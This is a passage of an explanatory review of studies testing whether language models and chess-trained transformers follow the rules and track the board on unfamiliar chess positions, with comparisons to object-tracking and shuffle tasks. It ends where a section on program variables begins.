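- *Random placement.* They put both kings and up to ten other pieces per side on random squares. They discarded boards on which the game was already over, and boards on which the side that had just moved was in check, which the rules forbid.

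They tested OpenAI's GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and GPT-5 in September and October 2025, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and a preview version of Google's Gemini 3 Flash in March 2026. All three companies have released newer models since. GPT-5 ran at minimal and moderate reasoning effort, Claude with extended thinking off, and Gemini at its minimal setting.

Models received the position in FEN, with instructions to give the strongest move in both UCI and standard notation, followed by a reason of at most three sentences. The prompt included a warning that an illegal move would count as a failed attempt. Because the move came before the reason, a model on a low setting that followed the instructions had to choose a move before it wrote anything about the position. If the software could not extract a move from an answer, the answer counted as illegal.

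The table gives the share of legal moves.

| Model | Notation scored | Well-known openings | Random legal play | Random placement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 | UCI | 37.2% | 17.6% | 4.2% |
| GPT-4o | UCI | 85.6% | 72.0% | 32.4% |
| GPT-5, minimal effort | UCI | 97.0% | 79.0% | 35.0% |
| GPT-5, moderate effort | UCI | 100% | 100% | 87.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, minimal | standard | 99.8% | 91.8% | 48.4% |
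| Claude Opus 4.6, thinking off | standard | 97.8% | 83.0% | 28.0% |

Every model did worst on random placements. But GPT-5 at moderate effort made no illegal moves in 500 positions from random legal play, none of which appear in the database. A position can evidently be new to GPT-5 without causing it to break the rules, as long as the model has room to reason. (Ten random moves by each side still leave many familiar patterns, though.)

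In random legal play, GPT-5 at minimal effort wrote an illegal move about 29% of the time in standard notation and 21% of the time in UCI, although each answer gave the move in both notations. Some of its errors were therefore mistakes in writing the move, so small differences between the GPT rows and the last two rows mean little.

Another problem with Claude's result on random placements is that a length limit cut off many of its answers. Anthropic's interface requires such a limit, and Pleiss and colleagues set it at 1,024 tokens. Claude reached it on 200 of the 500 random placements, on one position from random play and on none of the openings. Each time, it had started to reason in plain text, although the prompt asked for only the formatted answer. By the published rates, cut-off answers made up 197 of the 360 that counted as illegal on random placements.

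Excluding the cut-off answers lowers Claude's illegal-move rate on random placements from 72.0% to 54.3%. Neither figure is a good estimate of its ability. Claude probably started reasoning on the positions it found hardest, so excluding those positions makes the test easier, while counting the cut-off answers as illegal treats unfinished answers as wrong. Even the lower figure is far above the 2.2% for openings.

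### How much of the drop comes from checks

The side to move is in check in 54.0% of the random placements, compared with 3.4% of the positions from random play and 0.4% of the openings. In one random placement, White had a pawn on b7, one step from promotion, but was in check. GPT-3.5 promoted the pawn, and GPT-5 at minimal effort captured on d4 with a knight. Neither move got White out of check. At moderate effort, GPT-5 played a legal but very bad move.

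At moderate effort, GPT-5 made illegal moves on 21.9% of the random placements with a check and apparently on 0.9% of those without. Pleiss and colleagues give 0.9% as the lowest rate of any model but don't name the model, and only this one fits their other figures. The two rates imply 59 errors on the 270 boards with a check and 2 on the other 230, which matches its overall error rate of about 12%. On those counts, 97% of its errors were on boards with a check, the highest share they report.

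The share of checks therefore makes a great difference to the overall rate:

`random placements as tested: 0.54 × 21.9% + 0.46 × 0.9% ≈ 12%`

`with the openings' share of checks: 0.004 × 21.9% + 0.996 × 0.9% ≈ 1%`

Two errors on 230 boards are compatible with a true error rate of about 0.2% to 3%, so it is unclear whether GPT-5 at moderate effort does worse on random boards without a check than in openings.

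This calculation doesn't rule out an effect of unfamiliarity, because checks may be harder on some boards than on others. The side to move was also in check in 17 of the positions from random play, and GPT-5 at moderate effort made no illegal moves in them. With an error rate of 21.9%, the chance of that would be only about 1.5%. Checks seem to be harder for it on boards with randomly placed pieces than in positions from random play, perhaps because the attacking piece can stand in an odd place or because two pieces can attack the king at once.

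Checks don't explain the whole drop for weaker models. When the side to move was not in check, GPT-4o made illegal moves in 32.7% of the positions from random legal play and 51.7% of the random placements. This gap of 19 percentage points is roughly half the gap when positions with checks are included. The random placements also had fewer pieces, which should have made them easier to read.

To separate the effect of check from that of unfamiliarity, a tester would need many checks from ordinary games, and the openings contain only two. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Hu, Cao and colleagues (2025) collected a suitable set of 500 positions from online games. The side to move has exactly one legal move in each position and is in check in 479 of them. They asked models to evaluate the positions rather than choose moves, but a tester could use the same set to measure whether models choose legal moves.

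### Does reasoning help only in familiar positions?

Pleiss and colleagues also measured how good the moves were. They used the chess engine Stockfish to evaluate the position before and after each of the model's moves, and recorded the drop in *centipawns*, or hundredths of a pawn. They capped the loss for a single move at 1,000 and gave illegal moves the same penalty.

More reasoning reduced GPT-5's average loss everywhere, but by a larger proportion in openings than on random placements. The ratio of random-placement loss to opening loss therefore rose, although the difference between them shrank by almost two thirds.

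| Average loss in centipawns | Minimal effort | Moderate effort |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Well-known openings | about 51 | 12 |
| Random placement | about 846 | 299 |
| Difference | about 795 | 287 |
| Ratio | about 16 | about 25 |

Pleiss and colleagues emphasise the ratio and conclude that reasoning mainly amplifies memorisation. The ratio is a poor basis for this conclusion because it becomes very sensitive to small changes when the loss in openings is close to zero. If that loss fell from 12 to 6 and nothing else changed, the ratio would double, though the model would be no worse on random boards.

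The rise in the ratio also seems to come from the penalty for illegal moves. In the UCI answers, if only legal moves count, the average loss fell from 26.3 to 9.3 in openings and from 537 to 186 on random placements. The ratio was about 20 at both settings. (The averages cover somewhat different positions, since at moderate effort the model found legal moves on many more of the random boards.)

The results for random legal play also count against their conclusion. Average loss fell by 85.3% there, compared with 77.2% in openings and 64.7% on random placements. If reasoning mainly helped GPT-5 retrieve known positions, it should have helped most in the openings. Random placements did remain much harder, even though GPT-5 wrote far more on them before answering.

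### A small transformer trained only on chess

A much smaller model follows the rules far better on unfamiliar boards. In *Out-of-Distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025) trained a transformer with 270 million parameters to predict the move that Stockfish rated best in each of about 525 million positions from online games. The model receives a FEN line and chooses among 1,968 possible moves, and nothing prevents it from choosing an illegal one.

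Before training the model, the researchers removed every position that can arise only after a pawn has promoted, such as one in which White has three queens or two bishops on squares of the same colour. They then tested the model on such positions and on several other kinds missing from its training data, including the starting positions of *Chess960*, a variant that shuffles the pieces behind the pawns. In the most extreme set, White has a king, two to four rooks and three to fifteen knights against a lone black king.

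| Test positions | Legal moves |
| --- | --- |
| Familiar puzzles and other familiar positions | 100% |
| Puzzles with too many pieces of one kind, or bishops on the same colour | 99.6% |
| Other positions with bishops on the same colour | 97.6% |
| Other positions with too many pieces of one kind | 97.2% |
| Shuffled starting positions outside the Chess960 rules | 97.0% |
| Chess960 starting positions | 96.5% |
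| Rooks and knights against a lone king | 90.2% |

The most impressive result on unfamiliar positions is the 99.6% for puzzles, where the model made only four illegal moves in 1,000. In all four it moved a *pinned* piece, one that may not move because it shields its own king from attack. Pinned pieces appeared in 342 cases, so the model usually handled them correctly.

The figure for Chess960 starting positions is much weaker evidence than it looks, because every ordinary pawn advance is legal at the start of a game, however the pieces behind the pawns are arranged. In the 959 positions, the model made 851 pawn advances, which required no knowledge of where the other pieces stood. Of its other 108 moves, 74 were legal knight moves and 34, nearly a third, were illegal.

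In the set with rooks and knights, legal moves are easy to find because White has many of them and is never in check, since a lone king can't give check. But the boards look nothing like ordinary chess, and the model's strategy was much weaker. It chose Stockfish's preferred move only 2.0% of the time, compared with 67.7% on the unfamiliar puzzles. A 2026 version of the study, *Out-of-Distribution Evaluation of Rule-Based and Strategic Reasoning in Chess Transformers*, likewise describes the model's rule-following as robust and its strategy as more limited.

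Mészáros and colleagues also had the model play full games, with the current board as input on every turn. In tournaments against chess engines, 99.92% of its moves were legal in standard chess, 99.36% in Chess960 and 95.96% in Horde, a variant in which White has 36 pawns and no king. Although the model mostly followed the rules for moving pieces, it lacked part of the world state. It had no record of earlier positions, so it couldn't detect when one was about to occur for the third time and often let opponents draw by repetition.

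### Training, notation and checks

Training is probably the main reason this small transformer follows the rules better than large chatbots. It was trained on hundreds of millions of positions, so even a strange board was mostly a new combination of pieces and squares from its training data. Model size matters much less. Tang (2026), in *Generalization or Memorization?*, tested several models on 600 positions from checkmate puzzles. A general language model with three billion parameters made legal moves in 19.3% of them. After further training on chess games and writing, the same model reached 83.7%. Tang's KinGPT, which has only 25 million parameters and was trained from scratch on puzzle positions and their best moves, reached 98.5%.

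Another version of KinGPT, however, trained on positions from games between chess engines, made legal moves in only 28.3% of the puzzle positions. Tang attributes this to the kind of position in the training data, but the small number of positions could explain it just as well. This version had only 54,681 different positions to learn from, compared with 13.3 million for the puzzle version, and it went through them thousands of times.

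*Notation* is a second difference. The transformer of Mészáros and colleagues receives every board as 77 tokens, while a chatbot's tokenizer may split the FEN line of a strange board in unfamiliar ways. Hu and colleagues found strong signs that chatbots misread such lines. They took 500 positions without pawns and rotated each board by 180 degrees, so that a piece on a1 moved to h8. The rotation changes the squares but preserves every attack and check.

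They asked six models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, to evaluate the positions and to return no score if a position was illegal. Of the 3,000 answers on rotated boards, 1,367 contained no score, compared with 355 on the original boards. In the rotated set, 818 answers incorrectly objected that one side had more than one king. After the rotation, White's king usually stood on one of the two rows farthest from White's side, where it rarely stands in real games.

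Checks can't explain this difference, since both versions of a position have the same checks. Familiarity wasn't the only thing that changed, because the rotation also removed castling rights from 223 of the original positions, but that can't explain the appearance of a second king. Five of the six models ran without reasoning, so the result applies better to the low settings in Pleiss and colleagues' test than to GPT-5 at moderate effort.

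Reasoning reduces misreading but doesn't eliminate it. GPT-5 at medium effort scored 97% on the basic tasks in *ChessQA*, which include finding checks. When it failed on other tasks in the benchmark, it sometimes misplaced a knight or invented a piece. Adding a list of the pieces and their squares to the prompts improved results considerably, which suggests that reading the FEN line was an obstacle.

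Checks probably explain another part of the contrast. In three of the unfamiliar sets used by Mészáros and colleagues (the two sets of starting positions and the one with rooks and knights), the side to move is never in check. Mészáros and colleagues don't report how common checks were in the other sets. Testing their transformer on the random placements from Pleiss and colleagues would show how much of its advantage comes from easier boards.

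Changing the rules can test whether a model relies on familiar patterns without making the board harder to read. In atomic chess, a capture also blows up the pieces around it. In *Atomic Chess as a Counterfactual Benchmark for Quantifying Rule-Conditioned Generalization*, Co and Konuganti chose 200 positions in which this rule conflicts with good play in ordinary chess. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 lost 2.1 to 4.6 times as much of their winning chances per move under atomic rules as under standard rules on the same boards.

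The models probably did not misread the board, because the FEN lines were identical. They often worked out what an explosion would do and then played the move they had just shown to be bad. *Probing Policy-Level Memorization in Reasoning LLMs via Atomic Chess* reports that more reasoning narrowed the gap but did not close it. However, both studies measure move quality, and atomic positions may be harder to play well. Familiar habits can lead to a bad move even when a model reads the board and understands the rule correctly.

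### What people can do on strange boards

Pleiss and colleagues argue that people who know the rules would become slower on unfamiliar boards but would not make more illegal moves. Their evidence is an experiment on detecting checks. Reingold and Sheridan (2023), in *Chess Expertise Reflects Domain-specific Perceptual Processing*, tested 18 experts and 24 club players who had never entered a rated tournament. In each trial, a player searched six small boards for the one where two pieces attacked the king at once.

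| Players | Errors, symbols | Errors, letters | Time, symbols | Time, letters |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Experts | 0.6% | 0.7% | 3.6 seconds | 4.8 seconds |
| Novices | 0.5% | 0.8% | 4.9 seconds | 5.5 seconds |

The letters reduced the experts' advantage in speed but had no significant effect on accuracy. GPT-5 at moderate effort made illegal moves on 21.9% of the random placements with a check, so people look far more reliable.

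But the tasks are very different. Each small board had 16 squares and three pieces: a king, always in a corner, and two possible attackers. The random placements used a 64-square board and up to 22 pieces. The players also had 96 practice trials and only had to pick out a board, while the models had to find a legal reply to the check. Someone who spots a check may still reply illegally, by blocking with a pinned piece or moving the king to another attacked square.

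A change of notation differs from random placement, which also disrupts the relations between the pieces, as Reingold and Sheridan point out. A proper baseline would require people to find legal moves on the same random placements as the models, with the board in view and plenty of time. Pleiss and colleagues propose a human baseline on random positions as future work.

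## Unfamiliar games when only the moves are given

A model that receives only the moves has to work out the board position itself, so these tests come closest to showing whether it tracks the state. Researchers have compared real and random games this way, but mainly with small models they trained on chess for these tests. They have so far given general language models simpler tests.

### Models trained to report the board

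Walker and Lyons wanted to know which network designs can track state. Their models read a game one move at a time and output all 75 labels describing the state after every half-move, including those for the two move counters. The training games come from the website Lichess, and training penalizes every wrong label.

These networks output only board states, unlike general language models, and a chatbot gets no comparable training. The networks' results show how well a network can learn to track chess under very favourable conditions.

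Walker and Lyons compared a transformer with three recurrent designs called SLiCE, Mamba-3 and Gated DeltaNet. They trained each design at four sizes, from about 3 million to 43 million parameters. They tested the models on 10,000 human games, 10,000 games of random legal moves, and the same random games cut to the lengths of the human games. The table gives the exact-state accuracy of the largest models.

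| Model | Human games | Random play, human length | Random play, full length |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Transformer | 99.96% | 97.38% | 72.93% |
| SLiCE | 99.95% | 96.60% | 73.46% |
| Mamba-3 | 99.99% | 99.03% | 81.13% |
| Gated DeltaNet | 99.96% | 98.71% | 61.19% |

The first two columns show the effect of unfamiliar play in games of equal length. Accuracy falls by only one to three percentage points, but because it starts near 100%, wrong states become roughly 30 to 100 times as common. Smaller models lose much more accuracy; the second-smallest transformer drops from 74.44% on human games to 39.10% on random games of the same length.

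The models did not simply memorize whole games. About 17% of the move sequences in the human test set, counting every partial game, also occur in the training data, compared with about 1% in the full-length random set. When Walker and Lyons left out the repeated sequences, the largest models still got at least 99.93% of human states right. If the models depend on familiar material, it is something smaller than whole sequences, such as common piece arrangements or kinds of move.

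Errors take a while to appear in random play. In the first 20 half-moves of the random games, each of the four largest models was right at least 99.98% of the time. Between half-moves 80 and 100, their accuracy ranged from 86.50% for SLiCE to 96.01% for Mamba-3. Saariluoma's masters also followed random legal games almost perfectly at first and lost track later.

One wrong state does not necessarily make the later states wrong. The largest transformer made at least one error in 23.4% of the random games of human length. If errors were equally likely at any point and then persisted, about half the states in these games would be wrong on average, or nearly 12% of all states, but only 2.6% were. The model must either make most of its errors near the end of games or recover from many of them.

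### What the longer games add

The shortened random games are the beginnings of the full-length ones, so the last two columns of the table overlap. Accuracy on the later parts alone, worked out from the number of states in each set, is about 76% for Mamba-3, 67% for SLiCE, 66% for the transformer and 51% for Gated DeltaNet.

Gated DeltaNet does worst here mainly because it miscounts the moves. On full-length games it gets both counters right only 65.92% of the time. Ignoring the counters, it gets 87.43% of states right, which is better than SLiCE (84.64%) and the transformer (81.10%) and worse only than Mamba-3 (92.01%). About two thirds of its drop from 98.71% to 61.19% therefore comes from the counters.

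Its accuracy also drops suddenly, from 86.80% between half-moves 160 and 180 to 13.23% between 240 and 260. In the later range, it still gets 98.60% of the individual labels right, so on average only about one label in 75 is wrong. This is probably because the model picks each counter value from a fixed list, and it can't learn to pick 125 as the move number if hardly any of its training games last that long.

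The move number has no effect on what can happen next, but the other counter matters for claiming a draw. Walker and Lyons report the two counters together, so their figures don't show how much of the problem affects play.

The models also make more mistakes about the pieces in long games. This could be because they have more moves to follow, because few of their training games were that long, or because random positions get stranger as the game goes on. The three test sets aren't enough to separate these causes. A tester would also need very long games with ordinary-looking positions.

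Random games also show differences between models that score almost the same on human games. In one restricted version of SLiCE, a move can rescale each number in the hidden state but can't mix it with the others. This version scores 99.33% on human games, 0.6 points below the full version. On random games of the same length, it scores 91.26%, 5.3 points below the full version. Its smaller number of parameters doesn't explain the gap, since an even smaller model of the full type scores 94.40%.

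The evidence that richer updates help is mixed, however. Restricting Gated DeltaNet in a similar way, without changing the number of parameters, hurt the smaller models but slightly helped the largest one. Walker and Lyons's confidence intervals also account only for the choice of test games, not for how much the results would change if the same model were retrained from a different random start.

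### An opponent that looks for illegal moves

Balogh and Jelasity studied models that are closer to ordinary language models because they predict moves. The researchers wanted to know whether these models are sound, meaning they never choose an illegal move after a legal history. Each model uses the design of OpenAI's GPT-2 and has 86 million parameters. The basic versions learned only from lists of moves, while others also learned from the full set of legal moves, the board state or both.

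To look for failures, they had each model play Black against several automatic opponents. The strongest opponent works as follows:

1. It starts from the first ten half-moves of a game in the model's training data.
2. It tries each of White's legal moves in turn and checks how much probability the model then gives to its likeliest illegal reply.
3. It plays the move for which this probability is highest.
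4. The model replies with the move it considers most probable, and the opponent repeats the search.

The opponent itself always plays legally. It succeeds if the model makes an illegal move or wrongly predicts that the game is over.

The usual measure is the share of a model's moves that are legal on unseen games like those in its training data. The models trained on the largest collections scored between 99.75% and 99.98%. But the strongest opponent led a next-move model trained on ten million random games to make an illegal move in 97.2% of games. It did the same in between 38% and 39% of games against a model trained on 16 million human games from Lichess. If errors were independent, the Lichess model's ordinary rate of 99.85% legal moves would lead to an illegal move in only about 5% of games in which it makes 35 moves.

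The Lichess model was among the hardest to defeat, so Balogh and Jelasity tested it again after random openings. The table shows how often three kinds of opponent succeeded.

| How the opponent chooses its moves | 10 familiar half-moves | 20 random | 40 random | 60 random |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| At random | 10.7% | 24.4% | 36.0% | 49.5% |
| The legal move the model considers most probable | 28.7% | 20.3% | 24.4% | 35.1% |
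| The move most likely to provoke an illegal reply | 38–39% | 66.7% | 78.5% | 86.4% |

The success rate of an opponent that moves at random rises from 10.7% to 49.5%, even though such an opponent does not look for the model's weaknesses. Balogh and Jelasity conclude that the model has not captured the abstract transition rules. They attribute the model's earlier success to its sensible moves, which tend to lead the game back to familiar positions.

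But the random openings are also two to six times as long as the familiar one, so the comparison does not separate the effect of unfamiliarity from that of length. A familiar opening of 60 half-moves would have shown how much of the increase comes from length.

Some of the successes may also have little to do with the board. About 70% of the games in the Lichess collection end before checkmate or a draw under the rules, usually because someone resigns. It is therefore reasonable for a model that predicts human games to predict an early end, but this counts as a failure. In games from familiar openings where the opponent played the moves the model ranked highest, the model wrongly predicted the end in 21.2% of games and made an illegal move in only 3.0%.

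For the random opponent after a familiar opening, the corresponding figures are 2.4% and 4.9%, which don't add up to the reported total of 10.7%. Balogh and Jelasity give no such breakdown for the random openings, so it is unclear how many of the failures in 49.5% of games were illegal moves.

Illegal moves don't always come from the model having the wrong board position, either. Balogh and Jelasity consider only two kinds of error clear evidence of a wrong position: moving a piece from an empty square and moving the other player's piece. One of the most common errors for all models was choosing a piece that couldn't move, perhaps because it was blocked or the king was in check. The strongest opponent caused a larger share of such rule-related errors than the others did.

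### Are random games simply harder?

A model can learn to play legally in random games about as well as another model does in human games, which is some evidence that random games aren't inherently harder to follow. The next-move model trained on ten million random games made legal moves 99.86% of the time on unseen random games, compared with 99.85% for the Lichess model on unseen human games. The random games were also longer, averaging 97 half-moves rather than 70.

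This makes it less likely that Walker and Lyons's models struggled with random games only because those games are harder. It doesn't rule out that explanation, since making a legal move is much easier than getting all 75 labels right. Training a copy of their models on random games would test it more directly.

Training on random games did not make the models reliable in every situation. The model trained on ten million random games failed in 67.3% of games against an opponent that moved at random, although it had learned from this kind of play. Game length seems to be an important reason. Balogh and Jelasity excluded games of more than 150 half-moves from the training data, and many of their models suddenly became unreliable beyond that point.

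The clearest example is a Lichess model trained to spread its probability evenly over all legal moves instead of predicting the move that someone played. It made legal moves 99.98% of the time on human games, more often than any other model in the study, but failed in 91.4% of games against the random opponent. These games lasted about 142 half-moves on average, including the opening, so many of them must have come close to the limit or passed it. The ordinary Lichess model's games against the same opponent lasted only about 60, probably because it imitated players who were trying to win, and it often won.

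The two failure rates, 91.4% and 10.7%, may differ only because one model plays longer games, so they don't show that learning the legal moves directly makes a model much worse at following the rules.

### Weak play after a random opening

In an earlier experiment, random openings greatly reduced a model's playing strength. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, trained small transformers, called Chess-GPT, to predict the next character in 16 million Lichess games. The larger one has 50 million parameters, and 99.8% of its moves were legal. Against the weakest level of the chess engine Stockfish, it scored 69.6% in normal games and 16.7% when each game began with 20 random moves, counting a draw as half a win.

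Random openings may make any game depend more on luck, but this can't explain why Chess-GPT's score fell far below 50%, because more luck would only pull the stronger player's score towards 50%. A reader raised this explanation in the comments on Karvonen's earlier post, *A Chess-GPT Linear Emergent World Representation*. Karvonen then had two levels of Stockfish play each other 5,000 times. The stronger one scored 81.2% both from the normal starting position and after 20 random moves, and 77.9% after 40.

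A model that predicts human moves may play badly after a random opening because the players appear to be beginners, rather than because it has lost track of the board. Karvonen tested this explanation by calculating a "skill vector", the difference between the model's average internal activations in 2,000 games by strong players and 2,000 by weak ones. Adding this vector to the activations after a random opening raised the score from 16.7% to 43.2%, recovering about half of what the model had lost.

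The vector is the same in every position, so it contains no information about where the pieces are. The recovered strength must come from information about the board that the model already had. The other half of the loss may come from tracking errors, or the vector may be too crude to undo the imitation completely. Either way, measuring board tracking by the fall in playing strength on random material makes it look much worse than it is.

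### Asking general models to write out the position

A tester can't require a chatbot to output 75 labels, but can give it a list of moves and ask for the position in FEN. *ChessGPT* (2023) includes tasks of this kind. One gives a game of 71 half-moves that leaves 14 pieces on the board, and the correct answer is:

`8/6kp/6p1/Qp1N4/3P1p2/5P2/PP3qPK/8`

followed by the side to move and the other fields. The model has to discover, for example, that only one of the four knights is left and that it stands on d5.

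Cooper's *PGN2FEN* (2025) uses the same task as a benchmark for general language models. According to Walker and Lyons, it tests whether a model can reconstruct the exact final position. Exact reconstruction is a clear standard, but it gives an answer with one misplaced pawn the same score as nonsense.

Harang and colleagues give partial credit by comparing what can happen next in the true position `S` and in the position the model wrote, `S'`. Let `A_m(S)` be the set of all legal sequences of `m` moves from `S`. They define

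`precision = |A_m(S) ∩ A_m(S')| / |A_m(S')|`

`recall = |A_m(S) ∩ A_m(S')| / |A_m(S)|`

Precision is the share of continuations allowed by the written position that are actually legal. Recall is the share of actually legal continuations that the written position allows.

Suppose the game began 1.e4 e5, but the model puts Black's pawn on e6. White has 29 legal moves in the true position. In the model's position, White has the same 29 and can also advance the pawn from e4 to e5. One move ahead, precision is 29/30, or about 97%, and recall is 100%. If the model had instead put every piece on the right square but given Black the move, both scores would be zero, because White and Black have no moves in common.

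Small differences grow with longer continuations. If the same share `p` of moves stays legal at each step, the precision for `m` moves is `p^m`, so 29/30 falls to about 87% after four moves. In practice the share changes from step to step. Thirty legal moves at each step would give 810,000 sequences of four moves, so Harang and colleagues estimate the scores from random samples.

Harang and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-4o on 10,000 real games cut to between 5 and 50 moves. The average precision for four-move continuations was about 0.6 for the shortest games and 0.015 for the longest. If the share of legal moves were the same at each of the four steps, it would be about 88% for the shortest games and 35% for the longest. But they also report that the chance of a legal next move stayed near one. Both results can be true only if the written positions for long games allow mostly legal first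 moves and then go wrong very quickly, which seems unlikely.

Even if the decline is as steep as it appears from the scores, it doesn't show that GPT-4o relies on familiar patterns. A game is usually still in a well-known opening after five moves and has nearly always left it after 50. The longer games are therefore less familiar as well as harder to follow, and the test included no random games to separate the two effects. Harang and colleagues also caution that the wording of the prompt, and whether it asks for intermediate reasoning, can change the results substantially.

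Nobody seems to have published a study that gives the general models of 2026 only the moves and compares how well they track real and random games. The 2026 paper on *ChessArena* covers 13 models and more than 800 games, but it has the models play, so its results depend on strategy as well as tracking. The tracking tasks in *ChessQA* give the model a board position and then at most fifteen moves, so it never has to follow a whole game.

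The missing experiment would be fairly easy to run because Walker and Lyons have released all three of their test sets. A tester could give a chatbot the same human and random games, matched for length, and ask for the final position.

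## State-tracking errors outside chess

Chess has fixed rules and millions of recorded games, so a model can learn both the rules and the usual moves from examples. Other tasks also require a model to follow a changing situation, but with different rules and training data. If models make similar errors on those tasks, the cause is probably not specific to chess.

### Objects in boxes

Kim and Schuster (2023), in *Entity Tracking in Language Models*, had models follow objects as they moved between boxes. Here is a shortened item in the same style:

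> The key is in Box 1, the cup is in Box 2 and the coin is in Box 3. Move the key from Box 1 to Box 2. Put the bell into Box 3. Remove the cup from Box 2. Box 2 contains ...

The answer to this example is the key. The actual test items have seven boxes, up to three objects in each box and up to twelve operations. An answer counts as correct only if it lists exactly the right objects.

An operation changes at most two of the seven boxes, so a model can often answer correctly by copying the opening description. Kim and Schuster asked about every box at the start and after every operation. If each operation affected two boxes at random, the chance that none of `k` operations affected a given box would be `(5/7)^k`, which averages about 27% over all the questions. If each affected only one box, the average would be about 47%. So copying is probably enough to answer between a quarter and a half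 of the questions correctly.

Easy cases can inflate a probe's accuracy, as they did in an earlier study by Li, Nye and Andreas. The study used texts describing seven beakers of coloured liquid, and a probe read about three quarters of the beaker states correctly from a model's activations. Kim and Schuster found that 62.7% of the states were the same as at the start. Many other beakers were empty, which a model can learn from a single instruction to drain them. In the remaining 12.4% of cases, the probe was right only 3.1% of the time.

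Kim and Schuster separately scored boxes whose contents had changed. For these boxes, OpenAI's GPT-3 and Google's Flan-T5 mostly repeated the original contents. Among the models in their main comparison, only a version of GPT-3.5 consistently beat a baseline that guessed from the objects mentioned with the box. That model's accuracy fell as more operations affected the box, but it was still above 25% after seven. If errors were independent and permanent, the error rate would be at most 18% per operation.

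The model did much worse when some instructions moved the contents of a box without naming them. In those cases, its accuracy quickly approached the baseline as the number of operations grew. To follow such an instruction, a model has to track what is currently in the box, so it can't rely only on the sentences that mention an object.

The GPT-3.5 models had trained on large amounts of code, which seemed to explain their advantage. *Code Pretraining Improves Entity Tracking Abilities of Language Models* (2024) extended the test to open models and found reliable tracking only in those with at least 7 billion parameters and extensive extra training on code.

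Much smaller models can follow objects in ordinary stories. For *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models*, Drożdż and Heilbron (2026) wrote stories in which someone tidies a room, and asked 48 people and a range of models where an object ended up. When people had to name the place themselves, their accuracy fell from 87.2% for one object that moved once to 65.0% for three objects. A model with 410 million parameters matched people on an easier version that offered two possible continuations. Two models with about 70 billion parameters made almost no errors on either version.

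Drożdż and Heilbron also replaced the objects with nonsense words, or with things that cannot be put in a drawer, such as a volcano or silence. The models assigned the nonsense stories probabilities at least 10^17 times lower than the ordinary ones, yet their accuracy stayed within three percentage points of their accuracy on the ordinary stories. This resembles the comparison of real and random chess positions, except that only the names are unfamiliar. The sequence of movements is the same, as in an ordinary chess game played with renamed pieces.

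The stories are also easier to follow than they look. In the published examples, the answer is always the last container someone puts the object in, so a model can get it from a single sentence of the story without combining several moves.

Kim and Schuster trained a small model, T5, on the box task until it was almost perfect. New object names lowered its accuracy only slightly, but new wording for the same operations lowered it much more. A model that fails for this reason may have trouble understanding the instructions rather than tracking their effects.

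### Removing an object everywhere

Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, examined how models solve the box task. They trained probes on the activations of CodeLlama-13B, Meta's model for code, just before it answered. The probes detected whether an object was in the box being asked about with nearly 90% accuracy, compared with about 50% for guessing. But their accuracy in identifying which box each mentioned object was in stayed below 30%, compared with about 12% for guessing. The model seems to gather the facts about a box only when a question names it.

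The model also handles removals crudely. When an instruction removes an object from one box, the model becomes less likely to name that object for any box. This causes no errors in Kim and Schuster's items because each kind of object occurs only once. Tang and colleagues predicted errors in three other situations and wrote 300 items for each. The table shows how often the models wrongly left out the object.

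| Situation | Question | CodeLlama-13B | Llama 3.1 70B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The hat is in Box 3, and an instruction removes it from Box 0 | What is in Box 3? | 84% | 49% |
| Boxes 0 and 3 each hold a pill, and an instruction removes the one in Box 0 | What is in Box 3? | 56% | 27% |
| An instruction removes the peach from Box 1, and another puts it in Box 0 | What is in Box 0? | 62% | 1% |

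The hat example is debatable because a hat can't be removed from a box that doesn't contain it, so a reader might assume the box number is a mistake. The example with the two pills doesn't have this problem. When Tang and colleagues erased the removal signal from the activations, the missing pill reappeared in nearly three quarters of the failed items, which is good evidence that the signal caused the errors.

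A test with only the original items would have missed all this, because the shortcut and the correct rule gave the same answers on those items. Familiar chess openings can hide a shortcut in the same way.

### Shuffled objects

Shuffles leave less room for such shortcuts. Suppose three objects stand in the order ABC, and someone swaps places 1 and 2, then 2 and 3, then 1 and 3, then 1 and 2 again:

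`ABC → BAC → BCA → ACB → CAB`

The first two swaps together move the front object to the back, and so do the last two. A model can therefore compute both pairs at the same time and then combine them. It can also narrow the final order to ABC, BCA or CAB because the number of swaps, four, is even.

Li and colleagues found both methods in their models. In the idealised version of the pairing method, each layer doubles the number of shuffles combined, so seven layers can handle 128, more than the 100 in the training sequences. The models worked almost perfectly up to about that length and then failed abruptly. Those that used the odd-or-even shortcut generally failed sooner, and they still tracked whether the number of swaps was odd or even after they had lost the exact order. Models of the same design could learn either method, depending on chance factors such as the order of the training data.

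*A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) proves that an idealised transformer with a fixed number of layers can follow a class of problems that includes shuffles of three or four objects, however long the sequence. Such a transformer cannot follow shuffles of five objects if the complexity-theory assumption used in the chess proof is true. This is because shuffles of up to four objects break down into simple counting steps, which a transformer can do in parallel, while shuffles of five do not.

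Merrill and colleagues prove that common state-space models, including the original Mamba, have the same limit as transformers, even though they seem better suited to the task because they pass a running summary from one token to the next. These models update the summary in such a simple way that a fixed number of parallel steps can replace the whole sequence of updates. In experiments, transformers and these state-space models needed more layers as the sequences grew longer, while an ordinary one-layer recurrent network could handle sequences of any length. The researchers also describe a small change to state-space models that removes the limit.

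The proofs apply to models that must answer immediately, for sequences of unlimited length. A model that writes out the order after every shuffle can avoid this limit. Whether the proofs apply also depends on how a task describes the changes. Merrill and colleagues note that the box items do not belong to the hardest class, while a story in which people keep trading coins can belong to it. The box items usually name the object that moves, but when two people trade coins, a reader has to know which coin each already has.

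Li and colleagues' models and CodeLlama both compute the answer from the whole history instead of updating a record. This can still count as state tracking, just as someone who rereads a list of moves before every answer can know where everything is.

A better test is whether a model's answer depends only on the resulting state. Li and colleagues' models pass almost perfectly up to their length limit, but CodeLlama fails. If one instruction takes the peach out of Box 1 and another puts it into Box 0, the result is the same as if the peach had been in Box 0 all along, yet CodeLlama often omits it when listing Box 0's contents. CodeLlama combines the instructions incorrectly, and a model that kept a running record could make the same mistake.

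### Variables in computer programs

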